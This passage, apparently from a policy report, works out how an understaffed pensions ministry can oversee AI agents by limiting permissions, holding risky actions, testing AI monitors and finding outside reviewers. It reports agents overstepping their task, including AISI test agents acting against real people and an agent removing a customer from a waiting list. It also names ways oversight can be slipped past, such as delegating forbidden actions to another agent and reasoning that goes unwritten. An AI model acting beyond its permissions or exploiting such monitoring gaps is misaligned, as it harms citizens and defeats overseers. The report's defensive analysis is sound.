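Feedback probably matters as much as time on the job. A tax audit normally either brings in money or doesn't, so inspectors gradually learn which firms are worth a visit. The staff who valued property in Dakar seldom found out what a building was really worth, which may be why experience did not improve their estimates. The ministry's reviewers would seldom get feedback either, so experience may not improve their work much.

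## Ways to catch more misbehaviour with too few reviewers

The hypothetical ministry's two part-time reviewers examine 8 flagged actions a day. With a strong monitor and ranked flags, they catch about 37 percent of misbehaviour. Two full-time reviewers would examine 40 a day and catch 55 percent. Hiring and training take years, but the ministry can act sooner by having its agents do less, holding risky actions until someone reviews them, leaving more of the review to software, or borrowing reviewers from elsewhere.

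### Giving agents fewer permissions

Suppose the ministry bars its agents from three quarters of their current actions, which leaves 5,000 a day. If every kind of action carries the same risk, misbehaviour falls from 2 acts a day to 0.5. The 40 daily reviews then cover 0.8 percent of actions instead of 0.2 percent, so the threshold for review drops from 2.89 to 2.41 standard deviations above the average score for harmless actions. With the strong monitor, 78 percent of the remaining misbehaviour scores above the new threshold. Reviewers recognise 90 percent of the misbehaviour they see, so they catch 70 percent of all the remaining misbehaviour.

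| Reviews a day, monitor and order | Catch rate, 20,000 actions | Catch rate, 5,000 actions | Uncaught acts a day, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, strong, ranked | 55% | 70% | 0.90 → 0.15 |
| 8, strong, ranked | 37% | 53% | 1.25 → 0.24 |
| 40, weak, ranked | 17% | 31% | 1.66 → 0.35 |
| 40, strong, no order | 14% | 57% | 1.71 → 0.21 |

Most of the drop in uncaught acts comes from the agents doing less, and only a small part from better review. In the first row, reviewers catch about one act every three days, down from one a day, so a manager who judges them by their number of catches would think they had got worse.

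This leaves clerks with 15,000 actions a day that the agents used to take. If each takes three minutes, the work comes to 750 hours a day, or five hours each for 150 clerks. A ministry without those clerks will leave duplicates in the register and take longer to record changes of address. Clerks also make mistakes, and no monitor scores their actions.

The ministry's choice of which actions to bar therefore matters a lot. If it bars only the most dangerous 5 percent, such as payments, deletions and changes to bank details, the catch rate on the rest rises only from 55 to 56 percent. But the agents can no longer do the worst damage, and clerks take over only 1,000 actions a day, or about 50 hours of work. For most poor ministries this is probably the better choice. The agents could still prepare these changes for a clerk to carry out, but a clerk who clicks "approve" on hundreds of prepared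 changes a day is doing a reviewer's job and will get just as tired.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cybersecurity agencies from four other countries, describes agents as suited to repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised organisations to give agents only the permissions their approved tasks require, and to expand those permissions later. But Reid and colleagues point out that organisations often get an agent past their risk assessors by tightly limiting its actions, and are left with an agent that does only narrow, procedural work.

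Unlike any kind of review, permission limits work even when the monitor can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If an agent wrongly merges a widow's two pension records and the monitor doesn't detect the error, more reviewers would hardly help, but an agent without permission to merge records can't make that mistake.

But limiting an agent's permissions stops only the failures that people can predict, which is why Srikumar and Nguyen defend monitoring. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes an agent that did what its user asked partly by removing another customer from a waiting list, and then could not undo the removal. Most people would consider permission to edit a waiting list low-risk.

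The ministry also has to enforce the limits in its databases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a warning in an agent's instructions does not remove any of its capabilities. Where agents can pass tasks to each other, an agent that isn't allowed to edit bank details can ask another agent that is allowed to do it. Reid and colleagues recommend that the software recheck an agent's authority at every sensitive action, and that agents pass on only the permissions each task needs.

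The ministry can return permissions as evidence accumulates. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without counting a good record in one class as evidence for another. 300 correct address changes in a row would suggest an error rate below about 1 percent. That might be good enough for addresses, which a clerk can correct, but it isn't evidence that the agent can handle payments.

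### Slowing agents to the pace of review

Reid and colleagues propose limiting how many cases each reviewer handles in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. When the load exceeds the limit, the organisation has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

In the hypothetical ministry, the monitor flags about 1 percent of actions, so reviewers who can examine 40 flags a day can keep up with about 4,000 actions, and those who can examine 8 can keep up with about 800. Agents working steadily through an eight-hour day would reach 800 actions in 19 minutes. Applied every day, the rule would prevent nearly all of the agents' work, and which work was lost would depend on the time of day rather than its importance.

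The rule is more useful against a sudden shortage. If both reviewers spend two weeks on a security incident, at least 2,000 flags pile up unread. With a limit of 80 waiting flags, the agents would stop on the first day. Managers would then have to either do without the agents or find someone to review the flags, a choice they can otherwise avoid.

The ministry can also let most actions run and hold only the consequential ones. The central rule in do Nascimento's *The human-review queue is the next digital divide* is that when an AI system refers such a case to a person, any adverse consequence should normally wait for the review, so that nobody loses a benefit or misses a deadline because the software was uncertain.

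Holding the merge of 312 pairs of pension records works well. The widows go on receiving both pensions, and at worst the ministry pays some real duplicates twice for another month. Holding a pensioner's genuine change of bank account can do more harm, because the next payment may go to an account that no longer exists. The ministry has to decide what happens while each kind of action is held, and may have to offer some people cash at a local office.

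A ministry also needs enough reviewers for the cases it holds. Suppose 30 of the day's 202 flags involve serious, irreversible actions. Two full-time reviewers could decide all 30 the same day and still examine 10 other flags. Two part-time reviewers would decide only 8, leaving 22 more people waiting each day and about 440 after a month. A ministry with so little review time has to cut the agent's permissions first, until its reviewers can keep up with the cases it holds.

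Do Nascimento expects people with variable incomes, mixed documents or less common languages to end up in the queue more often, because software produces less certain results for them. Their waits can get longer even as the average improves, so do Nascimento recommends publishing the age of the oldest case and the wait that 90 percent of cases stay under. The same article describes how New Zealand's police used central case management and automatic routing to reduce a backlog of 5,000 non-emergency reports, which cut the wait for a response from up to two weeks to four hours. This suggests that better organisation can shorten a queue considerably. But it helps most where staff exist and work is reaching the wrong people, and the hypothetical ministry has only two reviewers to route cases to.

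Public bodies do sometimes pause agents. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that its agents had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test, in ways their task did not allow. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) says that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It could resume most of them by 1 October, but the work took several of its teams and help from the national cybersecurity agency. AISI was pausing research, and a minister would find it much harder to leave a benefits system switched off for that long.

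A hold can fail without anyone noticing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that software may record a reviewer's rejection but still run the action, unless it connects the decision to the point where the action takes place. The ministry can check for this with little effort by rejecting a harmless test action and seeing whether it runs.

Managers can also avoid pauses by raising the monitor's threshold, which shortens the queue without making the agents safer. A rule based on queue length alone is therefore easy to get around. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real cases to measure how many the reviewers catch. For a team that reviews 40 cases a day, five planted errors a week would take up 2.5 percent of its time. After 20 weeks, the team would know the share it catches to within about 6 percentage points, if that share is near 90 percent. A team that reviews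 8 cases a day would need nearly two years to reach the same precision using the same share of its time.

### Letting AI do more of the review

A better monitor could make the shortage of reviewers matter much less. The table shows the ministry's catch rates with ranked flags as the monitor's separation (its ability to tell misbehaviour from harmless actions) increases.

| Separation | 8 reviews a day | 40 reviews a day |
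|---|---|---|
| 2 (weak monitor) | 8% | 17% |
| 3.17 (strong monitor) | 37% | 55% |
| 4 | 65% | 78% |
| 5 | 85% | 88% |

At a separation of 4, two people who each review for an hour a day catch more misbehaviour than two full-time reviewers do with the strong monitor. At 5, the ministry could let the software block the 8 most suspicious actions each day without human review. This would stop 94 percent of misbehaviour and block about six harmless actions a day. Reviewers who recognise only 90 percent of the bad actions they see would lower the catch rate by approving the rest, so on these numbers a minister could reasonably question whether the ministry needs reviewers.

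These separations may soon be achievable. The test results for Anthropic's monitor of coding agents fit a separation of between about 3.2 and 4, and AI models are improving quickly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that AI companies already rely mainly on AI monitors to oversee their own agents internally.

Software can also read far more than people can. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for its harmful-output filters from 23 percent to about 1 percent. A lightweight check reads everything, and a more compute-intensive analysis reads only the small share that looks risky. The ministry could do something similar, with a lightweight model scoring all 20,000 actions for risk and a stronger one checking the few hundred highest-scoring actions against the pension rules.

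The usual objection to an AI reviewer is that somebody must check it. The ministry can't tell from its daily work whether its monitor has a separation of 5 or of 2, so it needs test cases written by people who know what can go wrong with a pension register. If the monitor catches 90 out of 100 such cases, its true hit rate on cases like these is probably between 83 and 94 percent. Writing 100 cases at an hour each would take the two part-time reviewers 50 working days, during which they would review nothing. They would also have to repeat at least some of the work whenever the supplier changed the model.

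Adding a second AI reviewer is a weaker check than it seems, because it can miss the same cases as the first. Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make the same errors as the systems they judge. If two monitors each miss 20 percent of misbehaviour, 4 percent gets past both when their errors are unrelated, but 20 percent does when they miss the same cases. Two monitors that have never been given the rules on survivors' pensions will both miss misbehaviour that affects widows, even if different companies made them.

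Monitors may also have less information to go on in future. Monitoring now typically involves one advanced AI model reading the actions and written reasoning of another, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The same monitor could score well this year and do worse next year against a more capable agent.

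Some tools look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. Goodfire, an AI research company, has built small detectors that pick up signs that a model is cheating at a task to get a better score. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports that these detectors work efficiently in real time. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, also builds monitors of this kind. But its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) said in December 2026 that the team's monitoring tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A pensions ministry shouldn't use such tools as its main protection when a leading developer won't yet do so.

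The ministry would also have trouble using these detectors. A customer who rents a model over the internet normally can't see its internal activity, so the provider would have to run the detectors. A ministry that runs its own model could install them, but would need machine-learning engineers to do it.

The reply shows that the ministry needs a few people who can test a monitor, which is a much smaller demand than ten full-time reviewers. If the ministry starts with a weak monitor, a few months of good testing that leads to a better one could easily be worth more than a year of reviewing flags. AI review therefore makes the shortage smaller, but the people still missing are among the hardest to find. Testing AI systems was the scarcest of the skills that GSMA's experts rated across Africa.

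### Reviewers from outside the ministry

#### Regional teams

Several small states could share a review team. Suppose five states each pay for one reviewer, and reviewers stay two years on average. Working separately, each state has no trained reviewer 45 percent of the time. If the states combine the five posts into one team, all five are empty at once only about 2 percent of the time, as long as people leave for unrelated reasons. If a single donor pays for the whole team, all five reviewers may leave together.

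A review team shared by five states mainly gives steadier cover and lets reviewers specialise. It doesn't reduce the number of flags per reviewer, because it receives the flags of all five states. If the states use the same agent, they can all correct a fault that reviewers find in one state.

Shared computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with cyberattacks, are the closest existing model. CERT-EU serves the institutions of the European Union, which have a common legal order and a secure budget. The Pacific islands are more like the low-capacity states in this report. Their regional team, PacCERT, opened in Fiji in the early 2010s and closed within a few years for lack of funding. Since 2018, officials from each government have shared warnings and advice through the Pacific Cyber Security Operational Network. The network costs less to run than a regional team, but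 each country still has to find people to do most of its own work.

A regional review team in Africa could have the same funding problem. OECD's *AI governance in Africa* draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 countries. They reported that monitoring and maintaining AI systems takes stable funding and technical skill, which are often missing once a pilot project ends, and that development aid is falling. The OECD recommends regional cooperation because individual countries are too small to do everything alone, but what it proposes is shared computing power, common tests and standards, and rules for exchanging data.

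States may find it easier to share test cases than reviewers. According to the OECD, Masakhane, a network of African researchers and linguists, has built open tests covering more than 100 African languages since 2018. A similar group could collect examples of agents mishandling pension records, using invented people so that no state has to reveal its register. Each ministry would then write only the cases that depend on its own rules.

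#### The model's provider

When a ministry rents a model over the internet, the provider's computers process everything the agent reads and does. The provider could therefore monitor the agent, probably with better software than the ministry could build. Only the provider can examine the model's internal activity.

However, a provider's staff are unlikely to know that a widow in this country can draw two pensions, and they may not read the language of the records. The OECD notes that most commercial AI systems were trained on relatively little African-language text, which makes them less accurate in those languages, and a provider's monitor could have the same weakness. The ministry would also be asking the provider to judge its own product, and would lose the reviewers if it changed providers or the provider withdrew.

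A state loses provider review if it runs an open-weight model, whose files anybody can download and run without the developer's involvement. The agents' commands and logs then stay on the state's own servers, so the developer has nothing to review and usually doesn't know the ministry is using the model. This is good for secrecy, but the ministry loses a layer of protection it may not have realised it had.

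More governments may run their own open-weight models as these models improve. Egypt, for example, has developed an Arabic model called Karnak, which the OECD describes as an open-weight platform that the government uses to support services and process documents. UK AISI found that recent open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A state therefore gives up little capability by running its own model, but it has to arrange all of the monitoring. It could pay a hosting company to do some of this, as long as the contract assigns someone to read the flags.

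#### Contractors and emigrants

A local contractor knows the language and can pay more than the civil service pay scale allows. Reviewing 40 cases a day takes about 2,500 hours a year, which would cost $75,000 at a hypothetical rate of $30 an hour. Reviewing 8 cases a day would cost $15,000. But the contractor has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the ministry, and a ministry reviewer could resign and come back as a consultant at twice the price. The firm that installed the agents should not review their actions, because any error it reports would reflect badly on its own work.

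Emigrants who volunteer to review cases remotely would give the ministry reviewers it can't hire. They know the language, and some know from their own families that one person can draw two pensions. Going from 8 reviews a day to 40 would raise the catch rate from 37 to 55 percent, but it would take another 40 hours of review a week. If each volunteer gives two one-hour sessions a week and spends ten minutes of each getting started, the ministry needs 24 volunteers. Those in North America could review cases during the ministry's evening, before the overnight payments go out.

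No government appears to have tried using emigrants to review AI agents' flagged actions from abroad, so it isn't clear how many would continue after the first few months. Some employers forbid outside work. The ministry would also need an official on duty with the power to act when a reviewer in Toronto sends a warning at ten at night. Otherwise, a bad payment might go through even though the reviewer had spotted it.

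| Outside reviewer | Secrecy | Language and local rules | Delay | What the ministry depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional team | Records cross a border | Language perhaps, pension rules rarely | A day or more if a clerk must answer questions | Other states and donors |
| Model's provider | The company already processes the records | Poor | Short, if mostly automatic | One foreign company |
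| Local contractor | Records can stay in the country | Good | Short | A contract, and a small pool of specialists |
| Emigrants | People abroad see the records | Good | Varies with time zones | A few spare hours from each person |

The ministry can reduce the risk to secrecy by hiding personal details. Reid and colleagues describe systems in which an agent works with placeholders, and separate software inserts the real names and numbers only where they are permitted. The same method could let an outside reviewer judge a merge without learning whose records it affects. But the ministry must choose carefully what to hide. A reviewer doesn't need names or account numbers to spot the error about the widows, but does need to see that one record is for an old-age pension and the other for a survivor's pension.

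### Training and keeping reviewers

The ministry's own reviewers avoid many of these problems, but they take time to train. A database engineer needs six months to learn the pension system, and someone has to teach it. The two part-time reviewers have ten hours a week for review between them. If they spend five of those hours teaching, they examine 4 cases a day instead of 8, and the catch rate falls from 37 to 30 percent for six months.

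Once trained, a third reviewer who can also spare an hour a day raises the total to 12 cases a day and the catch rate to 42 percent. The ministry needs nearly ten months at that level to make up for the catches it lost during the six months of training. If the new reviewer leaves within about 16 months of joining, the ministry would have caught more misbehaviour by not training anyone. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a trainee can do some useful work before the six months are up, but it shows why a ministry that trains reviewers also has to retain them.

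The table shows how different changes would affect the ministry's four reviewer posts. Reviewers now stay two years on average, each empty post takes nine months to fill, and training takes six months.

| Change | Share of time with a trained reviewer | Trained reviewers in four posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 2.2 |
| Train in three months | 64% | 2.5 |
| Fill posts in three months | 67% | 2.7 |
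| Keep reviewers for three years | 67% | 2.7 |
| All three | 85% | 3.4 |

Filling posts six months sooner helps as much as keeping reviewers for another year, and it may cost far less. Suppose a reviewer earns $15,000 a year and a 30 percent bonus persuades people to stay for three years. With an average of 3.2 posts filled, the bonuses cost about $14,000 a year and provide about half an extra trained reviewer, so each extra reviewer costs roughly $30,000 in bonuses, twice the salary. These amounts are invented, and a 30 percent bonus might not keep anyone offered several times their salary abroad. Faster hiring mostly requires permission to advertise a post before its holder has left, which the ministry may have to get from the finance ministry or the civil service commission.

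Some governments require staff to repay the cost of their training if they leave early. This could deter them from moving to a local bank, but it is unlikely to stop somebody with a foreign job offer, since the extra pay can cover the debt within months. It may also put off good applicants.

Many African governments already run training programmes. The OECD's examples include Ghana's One Million Coders Programme, AI lessons from the fourth grade in Egypt, and digital training for public officials in Togo. These broad programmes can enlarge the pool of future specialists, and a pensions clerk who understands what an agent is will ask better questions about one. But few graduates of these programmes could judge a flagged database command without further training at the ministry.

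Reviewers and clerks can also lose skills they already have. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping some decisions for people so that they stay in practice. In the ministry, clerks could go on merging a few dozen duplicate records a week by hand. This would take a few hours of clerical time, and somebody in the office would still know about the widows when the longest-serving clerk retires.

### What a poor ministry can do alone

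| Remedy | What it changes | Time to take effect | Can the ministry do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions | Number of actions, and the harm each can do | Days to weeks | Yes, if it controls its own databases |
| Pauses and holds | When actions run | Weeks | Yes, if its software can hold an action |
| Better AI review | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Weeks to months | Partly: it can rent a monitor but has to test it |
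| Contractors | Review hours | Months | Yes, with a budget |
| Emigrants | Review hours | Months | Yes, with legal permission |
| Regional team | Continuity and expertise | Years | No |
| Faster hiring and better retention | Number of trained reviewers | Six months to three years | Seldom |

The times in this table are rough estimates. The fastest remedies are mostly those the ministry controls itself, and they also need the fewest new people. They mainly burden the public and clerks, who have less say than a finance minister. A ministry that cuts agents' permissions should therefore also count how much work goes undone, or it may think the added safety has no downside.

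The remedies also work well together. With 5,000 actions a day instead of 20,000 and a monitor with a separation of 4, the two part-time reviewers would catch 76 percent of the remaining misbehaviour. About one act would get past them every eight days, compared with ten at the start, without the ministry hiring anyone. If the monitor could not distinguish half of the misbehaviour from ordinary actions, though, about one act would get past the reviewers every three days.

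Given these differences in speed, the ministry should probably begin by removing its agents' rights to make payments, delete records and change bank details. It could then rank its flags, hold the few serious cases its reviewers have time to check, and have the reviewers spend some of their hours writing test cases. In the same week, it should ask for permission to hire more reviewers, because hiring will take the longest.
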